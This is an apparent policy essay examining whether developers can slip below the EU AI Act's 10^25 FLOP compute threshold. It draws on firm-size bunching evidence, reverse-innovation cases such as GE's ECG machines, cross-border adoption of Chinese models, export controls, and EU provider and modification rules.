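Holding the algorithm fixed also doesn't determine how much compute training takes. A developer can keep the same architecture and methods but use less training compute by training a larger model on less data, which makes the model more expensive to run.

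A developer could also move work to the later stages of training. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because later training used little compute when they wrote. It usually took around 1% as much as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Under their preferred count, a developer could shorten pre-training and make up the loss afterwards without the later training counting toward the threshold. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero already took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The European and Californian rules count such training, so they are harder to get around this way than the rule Heim and Koessler proposed.

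They anticipate part of this, arguing that a model with little pre-training should still trail one with much more, because later improvements are available to everyone and some work better on larger models. This shows that models with little pre-training stay behind the leaders, but it doesn't show that they stay harmless. They also suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, as a buffer against future improvements.

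Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the step from ability to risk is the weakest. Some abilities appear in jumps, or seem to, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. How much harm an ability does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. If a dangerous ability first appears at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, cutting a training run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP would not remove it.

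### A reward for what developers already want

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because compute is a cost. He contrasts this with laws that put heavier duties on companies as they grow, such as the American Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates banks differently according to how much capital they hold. Economists have documented many bad incentives in such rules, but companies generally want to grow, which counteracts the incentive to stay small.

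Ball sees this pressure at both ends of the industry. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls have to economise. The largest companies have so much hardware that even a tiny gain in efficiency saves millions of dollars.

His examples are less convincing than his reasoning. He says a Cohere model outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters, but that compares size, not training compute. He also cites a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI for merging existing models into a better one. Merging takes very little new computation, but the Commission's guidelines add in the compute behind the models being merged, so the method doesn't lower the total that counts legally in Europe.

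A threshold adds to the existing incentive to save compute mainly for developers who would otherwise finish slightly above it. A laboratory at 3 × 10^24 FLOP gains nothing from the threshold, and one at 5 × 10^25 would have to cut its compute by four-fifths to benefit. For developers just above the line, the benefit of avoiding the systemic-risk duties could be substantial compared with the saving on chips. At Heim and Koessler's rough price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, the hypothetical company saves about $1.7 million by stopping early, plus whatever the duties would have cost.

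Developers also want more capable models, not just lower costs. DeepSeek and Moonshot both became more efficient and then trained their next flagship models with about three times as much compute. Ball is right that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, but he gives little weight to how readily companies use the savings to build more capable models, which brings them closer to the threshold.

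Heim and Koessler have the better argument for a single training run, because a developer using the methods available at the time can't cut most of its compute and keep its model's abilities. But laws last for years, and methods improve in that time. If a model falls below the threshold because of this natural progress, its developer has done nothing wrong, but the model is no safer. It leaves the same gap in the law's coverage as a model deliberately kept below the threshold to avoid regulation.

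### How economists detect avoidance

When a rule starts at a certain size, economists look for bunching: an unusual number of firms just below the line and too few just above it. Without the rule, the number of firms usually falls smoothly with size. For French manufacturers, it is roughly proportional to

n^(−1.8),

where n is the number of employees. By that formula there should be about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. In fact the number drops sharply.

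French firms with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report every labour contract to the authorities each month. A firm that could profitably employ 52 people will stay at 49 if the lost business costs it less than these duties would, while a firm that could employ 200 will accept them. This leaves a gap in firm sizes just above the threshold, which is wider the more expensive firms think the rules are. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the gap to estimate what the duties cost.

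In tax data on about 200,000 manufacturers, they found a bulge in the number of firms starting at about 46 employees and a gap lasting until about 59. They put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Firms also lingered below the line, with 12% of those that had 49 employees reporting the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Firms just under 50 were more productive than the general pattern for their size predicted, as one would expect if some were choosing not to grow.

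The spike in French firms at 49 employees, which had looked like a textbook case of avoidance, disappeared when Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted the employees differently. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, they rebuilt each firm's size from the payroll records of its individual workers, using the same definition as the tax form. The share of firms declaring fewer people than they employed rose from about 50% to 70% at 50 employees. Random mistakes would not explain the pattern of errors, because under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms with 50, by two among firms with 51, and so on, which kept the declared total at 49.

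Declaring a false size worked because the declared figure was often the only public one. A trade union looking for companies without a works council had to rely on it, and a wrong figure on the tax form carried no tax penalty. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the real size passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had thought misreporting could not explain much, because workers are hard to hide and France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009. They also reported a break at 50 in payroll data, though a fainter one. But a firm can declare 49 workers on a form that no inspector reads without hiding anyone. According to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the working paper on this research, even the lasting drop in the number of firms above the threshold appears only in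 declared sizes. The payroll reconstruction is the better guide to the spike because it follows the tax definition closely and explains the stepped pattern of errors, so much of what had looked like avoidance was probably evasion.

### Looking for a bulge below 10^25

Nobody can yet run this test on AI models with any confidence. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in the EU that its developer had reported above 10^25 FLOP (Inflection-2), a few others that Epoch AI estimated to be above it, including GPT-4, and perhaps a handful more. Epoch AI's later estimates for four efficient Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5, range from 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is around half the threshold, lower than a developer would need to stay to avoid it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 97% of the threshold, looks more suspicious, but one model can't form a bulge.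 Kimi K3, from a competitor under the same export controls, probably exceeded the threshold.

Even a complete list of models would be short, which would make avoidance of the threshold hard to detect. Suppose there were 40 models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About two of them should fall between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. If avoidance doubled that to four or five, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance, since five or more would appear about one time in 12 without any avoidance.

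Errors in the estimates make a bulge even harder to see. Garicano and colleagues show that their bulge is visible when the typical error in measured size is about 15%, but almost impossible to see when the error is about 50% on their logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.6. Estimates for K3 differ by a factor of two, depending on the assumed number of tokens.

A shortage of chips could produce the same bulge. If several laboratories can each get about 2,000 export-grade chips and want to finish within a few months, their models will cluster near the limit of that hardware, with few above it, and that limit might happen to be just under 10^25. A researcher could separate the two causes by watching what happens as hardware improves. A bulge caused by scarcity would move up with better chips, whereas one caused by the law would stay just under 10^25 until the Commission changed the threshold. Avoidance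 should also appear among companies with plenty of spare chips, and mainly among those that want to sell in Europe.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission lets a provider estimate compute by any method, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore compatible with a true count of 1.17 × 10^25, which is 17% above the 10^25 threshold.

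| Estimate | Range the margin allows | Side of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 × 10^24 (as for GLM-5) | 4.8 to 8.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | Either |
| 9.7 × 10^24 (as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 | Either |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

If a model's estimated compute is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the margin of error is too large to tell which side of the threshold the model is on. A careful developer who wanted to be sure of staying under would aim for less than 7.7 × 10^24, so even if many developers were avoiding the threshold, their models would be spread out rather than clustered just below it.

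The Commission introduced the 30% margin because exact compute figures are hard to get, especially before training ends. It doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, and providers have to keep monitoring their compute afterwards. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 in advance and then finds 1.17 × 10^25 in its chip logs has to notify the Commission within two weeks. But the margin lets a company that never checks closely explain an underestimate as an innocent error, whereas a French firm could not plausibly miscount a staff of 52 by 30% on its tax forms.

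Providers can choose how to estimate compute, which gives them more room than the percentage margin suggests. One permitted method multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission sets this share at 50% in its worked examples. Using 50% for DeepSeek-V3 gives 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 from the method based on parameters and tokens. This 44% gap is larger than the margin. DeepSeek's engineers would know the real share, and using it should make the two methods roughly agree. The guidelines allow a provider to calculate both ways and report the lower result in good faith, but not to enter a share it knows to be false. The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and those records would be the best evidence of whether a provider had acted in good faith.

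Notes written by the provider are self-reported, like the headcount on a French tax form. Payroll records exposed the French firms because they came from a separate system with heavy fines for errors. The nearest equivalent for AI is the records of the cloud company that rents out the chips. Heim and Koessler point out that the company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. But the company can't easily tell which of the customer's models used it, and a laboratory that trains on its own chips has no such outside record.

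## How products made for poorer markets reach richer ones

A model below the threshold leaves a gap in protection in Europe or America only if people there use it. Since 2009, business researchers have studied how often fridges, cars and medical machines designed for poorer countries end up selling in richer ones, and have found that it rarely happens. Chinese AI models are an exception, but most of the reasons for their success don't apply to models from India, Africa or Southeast Asia.

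### Frugal and reverse innovation

*Can frugal go global?* (Hossain, Simula and Halme, 2016) defines a frugal innovation as something people design despite shortages of money, technology or materials. It costs much less than competing products and is good enough for customers who would otherwise go without. It becomes a reverse innovation if it appears first in a developing country and then succeeds in a developed one, perhaps after changes.

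Jeffrey Immelt, then chief executive of General Electric (GE), and the business scholars Vijay Govindarajan and Chris Trimble introduced the second term, reverse innovation, in a 2009 article, *How GE Is Disrupting Itself*. Corsi and von Zedtwitz, in *Reverse Innovation*, quote the definition as innovations "adopted first in a poor country before being adopted in rich countries". Large companies had for decades done the opposite, Govindarajan told Kaul in *Reverse innovation isn’t optional. It is oxygen*, designing products for rich countries and then exporting them around the world. A Chinese factory that makes phones to a Californian design and ships them to California is also exporting, not practising reverse innovation.

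Reverse innovation also differs from low-end disruption. The management scholar Clayton Christensen called products "disruptive" if they are worse than those already on sale but can still upset the market. The term describes an effect on established sellers, whose new competitor may come from the same city. Reverse innovation concerns which country adopts a product first, whether or not established sellers are harmed.

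Later researchers widened the definition. *Typology of Reverse Innovation*, by von Zedtwitz, Corsi, Søberg and Frega, divides innovation into four stages: having the idea, developing the product, launching it in a first market and launching it in a second. Each stage can take place in an advanced or an emerging economy, which gives 16 patterns. *Reverse open innovation* (Cortonesi, Cahen and Borini, 2019) reports that ten of the 16 count as reverse innovation.

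The wider definition suits AI better. DeepSeek conceived and developed V3 in China but released its parameters worldwide at once, so no poor country adopted the model before rich ones did. DeepSeek is also only partly frugal, because its engineers had a limited supply of chips but many of its customers were not poor.

### GE's portable electrocardiograph

An electrocardiograph, or ECG machine, records the heart's electrical signals. GE wanted one that Indian doctors could carry to villages. According to McGregor (2008), in *GE*, its engineers started from a 15-pound machine that had cost $5.4 million and taken three and a half years to develop. They had to fit the same technology into a machine weighing less than three pounds, within 18 months, at 60% of the wholesale cost. Eight of the nine engineers worked in India. They adapted a dust-tolerant printer used in bus-station kiosks and bought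 a commercial chip for a quarter of the price of a custom one. They also simplified the software that interprets the heart signals, because it used too much memory. GE spent $500,000 on the project.

The result was the MAC 400, which GE launched in India in 2008. Business Standard reported a price of $800 to $1,000 and first-year sales of 3,600 machines. Deccan Herald reported that it cost about a third as much as an imported equivalent.

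GE introduced a more elaborate machine, the MAC 800, in China the same year, with a colour screen and a keypad like a mobile phone's. In its American launch announcement, GE (2009) described it as developed "in China, for China", while Business Standard called it an update of the Indian MAC 400. Both can be true, since PharmAsia News' *GE Healthcare To Market India-Developed Portable Heart Monitor* credits engineers in both countries and traces the machine's forerunner to India.

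GE could not sell the MAC 800 in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it. Under the FDA's 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. GE Healthcare's *510(k) Summary* (2009) compares the MAC 800 with the MAC 1600, another GE machine, and lists engineering and safety tests. The comparison required no clinical studies. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record (2009), the agency received the application on 28 January 2009 and cleared the machine 22 days later.

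GE announced the American launch on 13 March. *Innovation Trickles in a New Direction* (Jana, 2009) reports a price of $2,500, 80% below machines with similar capabilities. That was still at least two and a half times the price of the MAC 400 in India. GE aimed the $2,500 machine at family doctors, rural clinics and visiting nurses, who couldn't afford or carry the larger machines. It expected first-year American sales of only $2.5 million, or about 1,000 machines at full price. At the time, GE had made about a third of the ECG machines in American hospitals and clinics.

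A cheaper Indian model, the MACi, also sold abroad. GE reported that exports made up 80% of the MACi's revenue six months after its launch, with sales in Germany, Italy and the United States, according to Mathew's *Designed for India works well abroad, find medical MNCs*. GE gave no breakdown by country, so most of the exports may have gone to other developing countries.

The example used most often in the literature is this one, in which an American company sold its own product in its home market. GE already had a machine cleared by regulators to compare the new one with, a sales force that knew American clinics and a name that doctors trusted, all of which an Indian start-up with the same device would have lacked.

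### How often products make this journey

Hossain and colleagues describe four patterns of spread, with an example of each. ChotuKool, a $70 fridge that can run on a battery, stayed in India. The Tata Nano, a $2,500 car, reached nearby countries such as Nepal and Sri Lanka. A solar-powered cash machine from the Indian start-up Vortex got as far as Djibouti and Madagascar. GE's $15,000 portable ultrasound machine, launched in China in 2002, earned $278 million in six years and came to be used in American ambulances and emergency departments. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the patterns, so the cases aren't evidence of how common each pattern is. But they judge from earlier work that only a few frugal products reach rich markets.

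Some products fail to spread because they solve a local problem. M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile phone banking system, has little to offer people who already have bank accounts. Regulation stopped the Tata Nano, which couldn't meet Europe's newly tightened standards for emissions and crash safety.

In *Patterns of Frugal Innovation in Healthcare*, Arshad, Radić and Radić (2018) searched five databases for healthcare products and methods that researchers had labelled frugal, and found 50 with enough information to study.

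| Who developed it | Number | In one country only | In more than five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational companies | 13 | 23% | over 50% |
| Universities and other researchers | 22 | 50% | over 30% |
| Grassroots entrepreneurs | 12 | almost 60% | – |
| All 50, including other developers | 50 | over 40% | almost as many |

These figures probably overstate how far frugal products spread. A device that never left its district is less likely to appear in an English-language journal, and the countries counted in "more than five countries" could all be poor. About three-quarters of the innovators came from industrialised countries in the first place. The difference between multinationals and local entrepreneurs is what one would expect given GE's advantages, but the groups are too small for the exact percentages to be reliable.

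Corsi and von Zedtwitz also found that few reverse innovations had had a global impact, and that Western companies controlled most of the flow from China and India. They expected this to change. Their examples include Huawei, a telecommunications company that sold first in Russia, Asia and South America and moved into Europe and the United States once it had enough experience.

### What carries over to AI

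*From Frugal Innovation to Sustainable Frugal AI (2025)*, a conference paper, applies these ideas to AI using secondary data from China, India and Vietnam. It proposes a model of how developers build frugal AI systems and bring them into use. The paper presents the three countries as pioneers whose methods could spread, but acknowledges that little is known about how to scale frugal AI globally. It is therefore better evidence about how developers create these systems than about whether anyone in Europe or the United States uses them.

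*Frugal AI* (2026), a podcast summary from Cambridge Judge Business School, reports high interest in frugal AI from a range of organisations, including British hospitals. But interest is much weaker evidence than adoption, and the speakers promote frugal AI. One of them also says that such tools need to be very specific to a particular problem, which makes them harder to export. A speech system for a language with 40,000 speakers, for example, faces the same obstacle as M-Pesa.

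DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai make a different kind of product, a general-purpose model that is as useful for writing software in Berlin as in Beijing. Hossain and colleagues suggest that frugal products spread faster when businesses buy them as a platform for their own services, as banks did with Vortex's cash machines, and that reaching rich markets may require state-of-the-art technology. Businesses can build services on the large Chinese models, which are also state of the art. The study's four hand-picked cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning is plausible because a few thousand software companies are easier to reach than millions of households.

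AI models also avoid most of the costs that kept other products at home. The Nano needed factories and dealers, whereas anyone can copy a file of parameters at almost no cost. Unlike the FDA's procedure for the MAC 800, the AI Act and the three American state laws do not require a regulator's approval before release. Hossain and colleagues thought it extremely rare for a product to reach rich countries without first spreading to economies similar to its home market. They acknowledged that the internet made this possible in theory, and Chinese AI laboratories have since done it several times.

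### How the models cross borders

Downloading is the simplest route. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than a billion times and were the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A company that downloads a model can run it on its own machines without the developer's knowledge, and nobody in China can later switch it off.

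Most companies would rather rent access to a model than run one, so firms in the importing country host Chinese models and charge for their use. Z.ai's models are available through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Jürgen Seitz, a professor at Germany's Offenburg University, has urged Europeans to run Chinese models on European servers as a transitional step while Europe develops its own, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*. With local hosting, customers' data need not go to China.

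Routing services such as OpenRouter let software developers use many companies' models through one connection. A developer may then need to change only a line of code to switch from an American model to a Chinese one, which is a much smaller commitment than buying a different ECG machine.

The last route is the hardest for users to see, because the model has a domestic name. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by a government programme called Geniac. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. Qwen is the base for another Geniac project, by the laboratory Abeja, for the current version of Singapore's SEA-LION, and for K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates.

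Japan, Singapore and the Emirates are all rich, so these models are good evidence that Chinese AI reaches richer countries. They don't yet show that it reaches places where the European and American thresholds apply. National AI projects also build on American models, which underlie more than a third of the projects that use open models, according to the National Law Review.

### What the adoption figures measure

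CNBC reported, according to Lingua Sinica, that American companies have sent more than 30% of their weekly OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models since early February 2026, up from 11% the year before. Lower cost was the main reason. The National Law Review puts the Chinese share of all OpenRouter traffic, measured in tokens, at about 61% in mid-2026. If both figures are right for the same period, Chinese models are considerably more popular with OpenRouter's other users than with American companies.

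| Measure | Figure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of American companies' OpenRouter traffic | over 30%, up from 11% | Lingua Sinica, citing CNBC | Leaves out companies that buy directly from a developer or a cloud service |
| Chinese share of all OpenRouter tokens | about 61% | The National Law Review | Worldwide; counts tokens, not users or spending |
| Qwen downloads | over 1 billion | The National Law Review | Worldwide; one user or program can download a model many times |
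| New derivative models based on Qwen | about 40% | The National Law Review | Says nothing about how many people use the derivatives |
| Growth in DeepSeek downloads since January 2025 | nearly 1,000% | The National Law Review, citing the US government | Starts from the month in which R1 made DeepSeek famous |

OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and care about price. A bank with a direct contract with Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't appear in its data at all. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because users can afford to let them write more. As an extreme example, suppose that all the Chinese traffic went to DeepSeek V4 at $0.87 per million output tokens, and all the rest to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50. Treating every token as output, the Chinese share of spending would be

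(0.61 × 0.87) ÷ (0.61 × 0.87 + 0.39 × 50) ≈ 2.6%.

The real share of revenue must be higher, since many American models cost less than Fable 5 and many Chinese ones cost more than DeepSeek V4. Still, 61% of the tokens could easily be a small share of revenue. Token counts are the better measure here despite their bias, because the argument about thresholds depends more on use than on revenue.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable published figure for Europe. According to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, many Europeans have seen China's open models as an alternative to expensive American services. The article also cites a report by the former central banker Mario Draghi that the EU depends on foreign providers for more than 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. European developers probably use the Chinese models too, but this is an inference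 from how heavily American developers use them.

The figures also combine models on both sides of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In July 2026, eight Chinese models appeared in OpenRouter's ranking, with GLM-5.2 in fourth place. Its predecessor, GLM-5, took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so GLM-5.2 may also be below the threshold. Kimi K3 probably exceeded it, so traffic to that model doesn't support the argument in Europe.

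### Models from India, Africa and Southeast Asia

No comparable evidence of spread has emerged for Sarvam's models from India, Lelapa's InkubaLM from South Africa or SEA-LION. Few such models exist. Stanford University's AI Index, cited in the National Law Review, credits American organisations with 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones with 35, and those of no other country with more than eight.

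Models mostly move the other way, from richer markets to poorer ones. Sarvam-M started from a French model, and SEA-LION from American and then Chinese ones. Their developers add knowledge of local languages, which is valuable at home but of little use to a German company that could download the original model. A London clinic with many Hausa-speaking patients might use InkubaLM, much as GE's small ECG machine found a niche among visiting nurses, but a model that small poses no systemic risk.

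The evidence therefore supports the third premise well for Chinese laboratories that are short of chips, but barely supports it for developers who are short of money. DeepSeek and its rivals succeeded without an American sales network like GE's because they published their models' parameters, which let other companies distribute the models. A national programme or a small start-up could do the same, but it lacks a model that people elsewhere would prefer to Qwen.

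### China's export controls

Beijing could reduce the supply of Chinese models to other countries. In June 2026, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, The Decoder reported, citing Reuters. An expert panel had outlined a stricter scheme in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or remain unpublished.

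On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft list of 40 technologies for export control, 23 of them related to AI. The public can comment until 15 November. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists three technical tests for models: 10^26 FLOP of computation, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings. It describes training on important Chinese data as a separate ground for control, whereas The Straits Times treats it as an additional condition.

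Two of these tests would exempt efficient models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and GLM-5, which has 744 billion. Both were trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is large enough to be covered. A small model can meet the ranking test if it performs well enough. GLM-5.2 reached fifth place on a leading index of model ability in July, so a later model like it might need a licence however little computation it took to train.

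The draft would also leave many exports unrestricted. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. According to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, the commerce ministry would exempt technology that is already public and grant automatic licences for open-source development. But installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, which could make it harder for foreign firms to host Chinese models.

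Exporters of the technologies on the list must already register, even though the list is still a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions of the list, and interprets it as a way for Beijing to collect data before deciding what to license. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. So far, the rules have been a formality for at least these two laboratories. The final version could be stricter, since the ministry says it worries that attackers could use the most capable systems against critical infrastructure, a concern American legislators share.

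### American restrictions and buyers' distrust

Officials in Washington have spent months debating whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. In 2025 the Department of Commerce put Z.ai on its trade blacklist, which limits what American companies may supply to the firm. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (21 October 2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's objection to American sanctions. The Straits Times describes those sanctions as still only potential. The National Law Review warns that American companies subject to export controls may already risk violating those controls by the way they use a Chinese model.

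An existing American rule could extend further. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 brought some model parameters under American export law, including those trained abroad in facilities built around American chips. The Department of Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but never formally removed it. The rule's controls on model parameters cover advanced closed models, so reviving it would not obviously affect the open models that have spread most widely.

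Other American restrictions have made Chinese models more attractive. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after their release. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, but Seitz uses the suspension as his main argument for Chinese models. On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan that includes measures to take if a provider or foreign government cuts off access to a model.

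Local hosting weakens distrust of Chinese models as a barrier, because it removes one of the two causes. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers doesn't have to worry about a Chinese firm reading its data, but it is still using a model that Chinese developers trained under Chinese censorship rules. Lingua Sinica found that an earlier model, GLM-4.7, stopped answering when questions touched on subjects such as the activist Ai Weiwei. It also cites research in which developers struggled to remove such behaviour by retraining. In one case, a version of DeepSeek retrained for India also refused questions about Prime Minister Modi.

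Those defects matter a great deal to a news service or a school, but less to a company that wants software written. GLM-5.2 writes software for about a sixth of the cost of comparable American models, a slightly larger discount than GE offered American doctors on the MAC 800. A ban could stop Amazon from selling access to such a model, but it would be much harder to enforce against companies that had already downloaded it.

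## When the law applies to a foreign model used in a regulated market

European law applies when a European company runs an Indian or Chinese model on its own servers, even if the model took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer has some duties, the European Commission can impose heavier ones on a particular model, and separate rules cover risky uses such as medicine. The argument's fourth premise is that none of these rules is equivalent to the safeguards that apply above the threshold. For open-weight models, the premise is mostly right about Europe and almost entirely right about the three American state laws.

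### Placing a model on the market

The AI Act applies to any developer, anywhere in the world, who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it is enough to upload the model to a public website from which Europeans can download it, or to offer it through a programming interface, a cloud service or a phone app. Using a model only internally also counts if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects people's rights.

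The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the website that hosts it. A laboratory in Bengaluru can therefore have duties under European law even if it has never dealt with a European customer. The commercial activity requirement may exclude some purely academic releases, but a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services probably meets it.

A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before placing a model on the market there. This gives regulators someone in their jurisdiction to deal with.

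### What the open-source exemption removes

The provider of an open-source model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP doesn't need a representative and is exempt from two of the four basic duties: writing technical documentation and giving information to firms that build on the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption reflects the idea that publishing a model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use already makes it fairly transparent. The two copyright-related duties still apply because publication doesn't reveal what the developer trained the model on.

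A downloadable model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it free of charge. A developer loses the exemption by restricting the model to research, or by requiring a separate licence for commercial use or for companies with more than a certain number of users. The developer may sell optional services alongside the model, so it seems it can charge for access through its own servers and keep the exemption, as long as the parameters are also free to download. The licence may also include narrow safety restrictions.

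The exemption ends if a model has systemic risk. Moonshot would have to meet the full set of duties for Kimi K3 if, as seems likely, training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Below that level, the exemption leaves regulators without a European contact for the providers that are hardest to reach.

Developers of some of the best-known efficient models also have extra time to publish training-data summaries. According to the European Commission, the deadline is 2 August 2027 for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, which include DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The guidelines apply this transitional period to a model's whole life and treat later training by the same provider as part of the same model. If DeepSeek made V3.2 by continuing V3's training, it could argue that the August 2027 deadline also applies to V3.2, which was released in December 2025.

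### When the developer excludes Europe

Suppose a laboratory supplies a model to a software company in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The Commission regards the model as placed on the EU market once the product is on sale in France. It regards the laboratory as the model's provider.

The laboratory can avoid this by excluding European distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If the Singaporean company sells its product in France anyway, that company becomes the provider of the model.

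This rule ensures that a company is responsible, but that company may be badly placed to comply. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen. A licence that forbids use in Europe probably doesn't grant the freedoms the Commission requires for the open-source exemption, so the company would probably have to provide the technical documentation too. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the company would also have to evaluate and reduce the model's systemic risks. Most firms in that position would choose a different model, or break the laboratory's licence and hope to avoid detection.

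### The one-third rule

Companies often train a foreign model further on their own data before using it. The Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the further training takes more than a third of the original training compute:

C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

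Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that modifies it becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of that, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching this threshold would require training on about 5 trillion more tokens, a third of what DeepSeek used. Rakuten built its AI 3.0 on V3. If Rakuten offered that model in Europe under its own name, DeepSeek would normally remain the provider unless Rakuten's own training passed the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach it at present and describes the rule as forward-looking.

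A modifier who neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it uses a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. SEA-LION's developers added 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is about 1% of the original compute and far below a third. If Meta had kept the model's training data and compute secret, the same work would have been more than twice the fixed figure. A developer that publishes little about its training can therefore cause companies that modify its model to count as providers.

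Modifiers who become providers have to document only their changes, and their copyright policy and training-data summary have to cover only the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

The one-third test works badly for reinforcement learning, which can change a model's abilities greatly with little compute. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition to 71% using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If another company had done the same to V3, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat that company as the provider, because what ultimately matters is whether the model changed significantly, but a company that relied on the numerical test would not expect this.

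The one-third test also leaves a gap near the higher threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a European company trained it further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5% of the original compute, the cumulative total would reach 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The company wouldn't be the provider under that test, and DeepSeek wouldn't have done the extra training. The guidelines don't make clear who, if anyone, would have to notify the Commission.

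### Designating a model below 10^25

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act is the most direct answer to the fourth premise. It lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk whatever its compute, if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the text of the act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

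Designation would remove the open-source exemption. The developer would need a European representative and full documentation, and would have to evaluate the model for systemic risks. It would have to wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment, and would need new reasons.

There is no public sign that the Commission had designated any model in this way by early December 2026. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). The scientific panel, whose 60 experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, has only recently begun its work and held its second regular meeting on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

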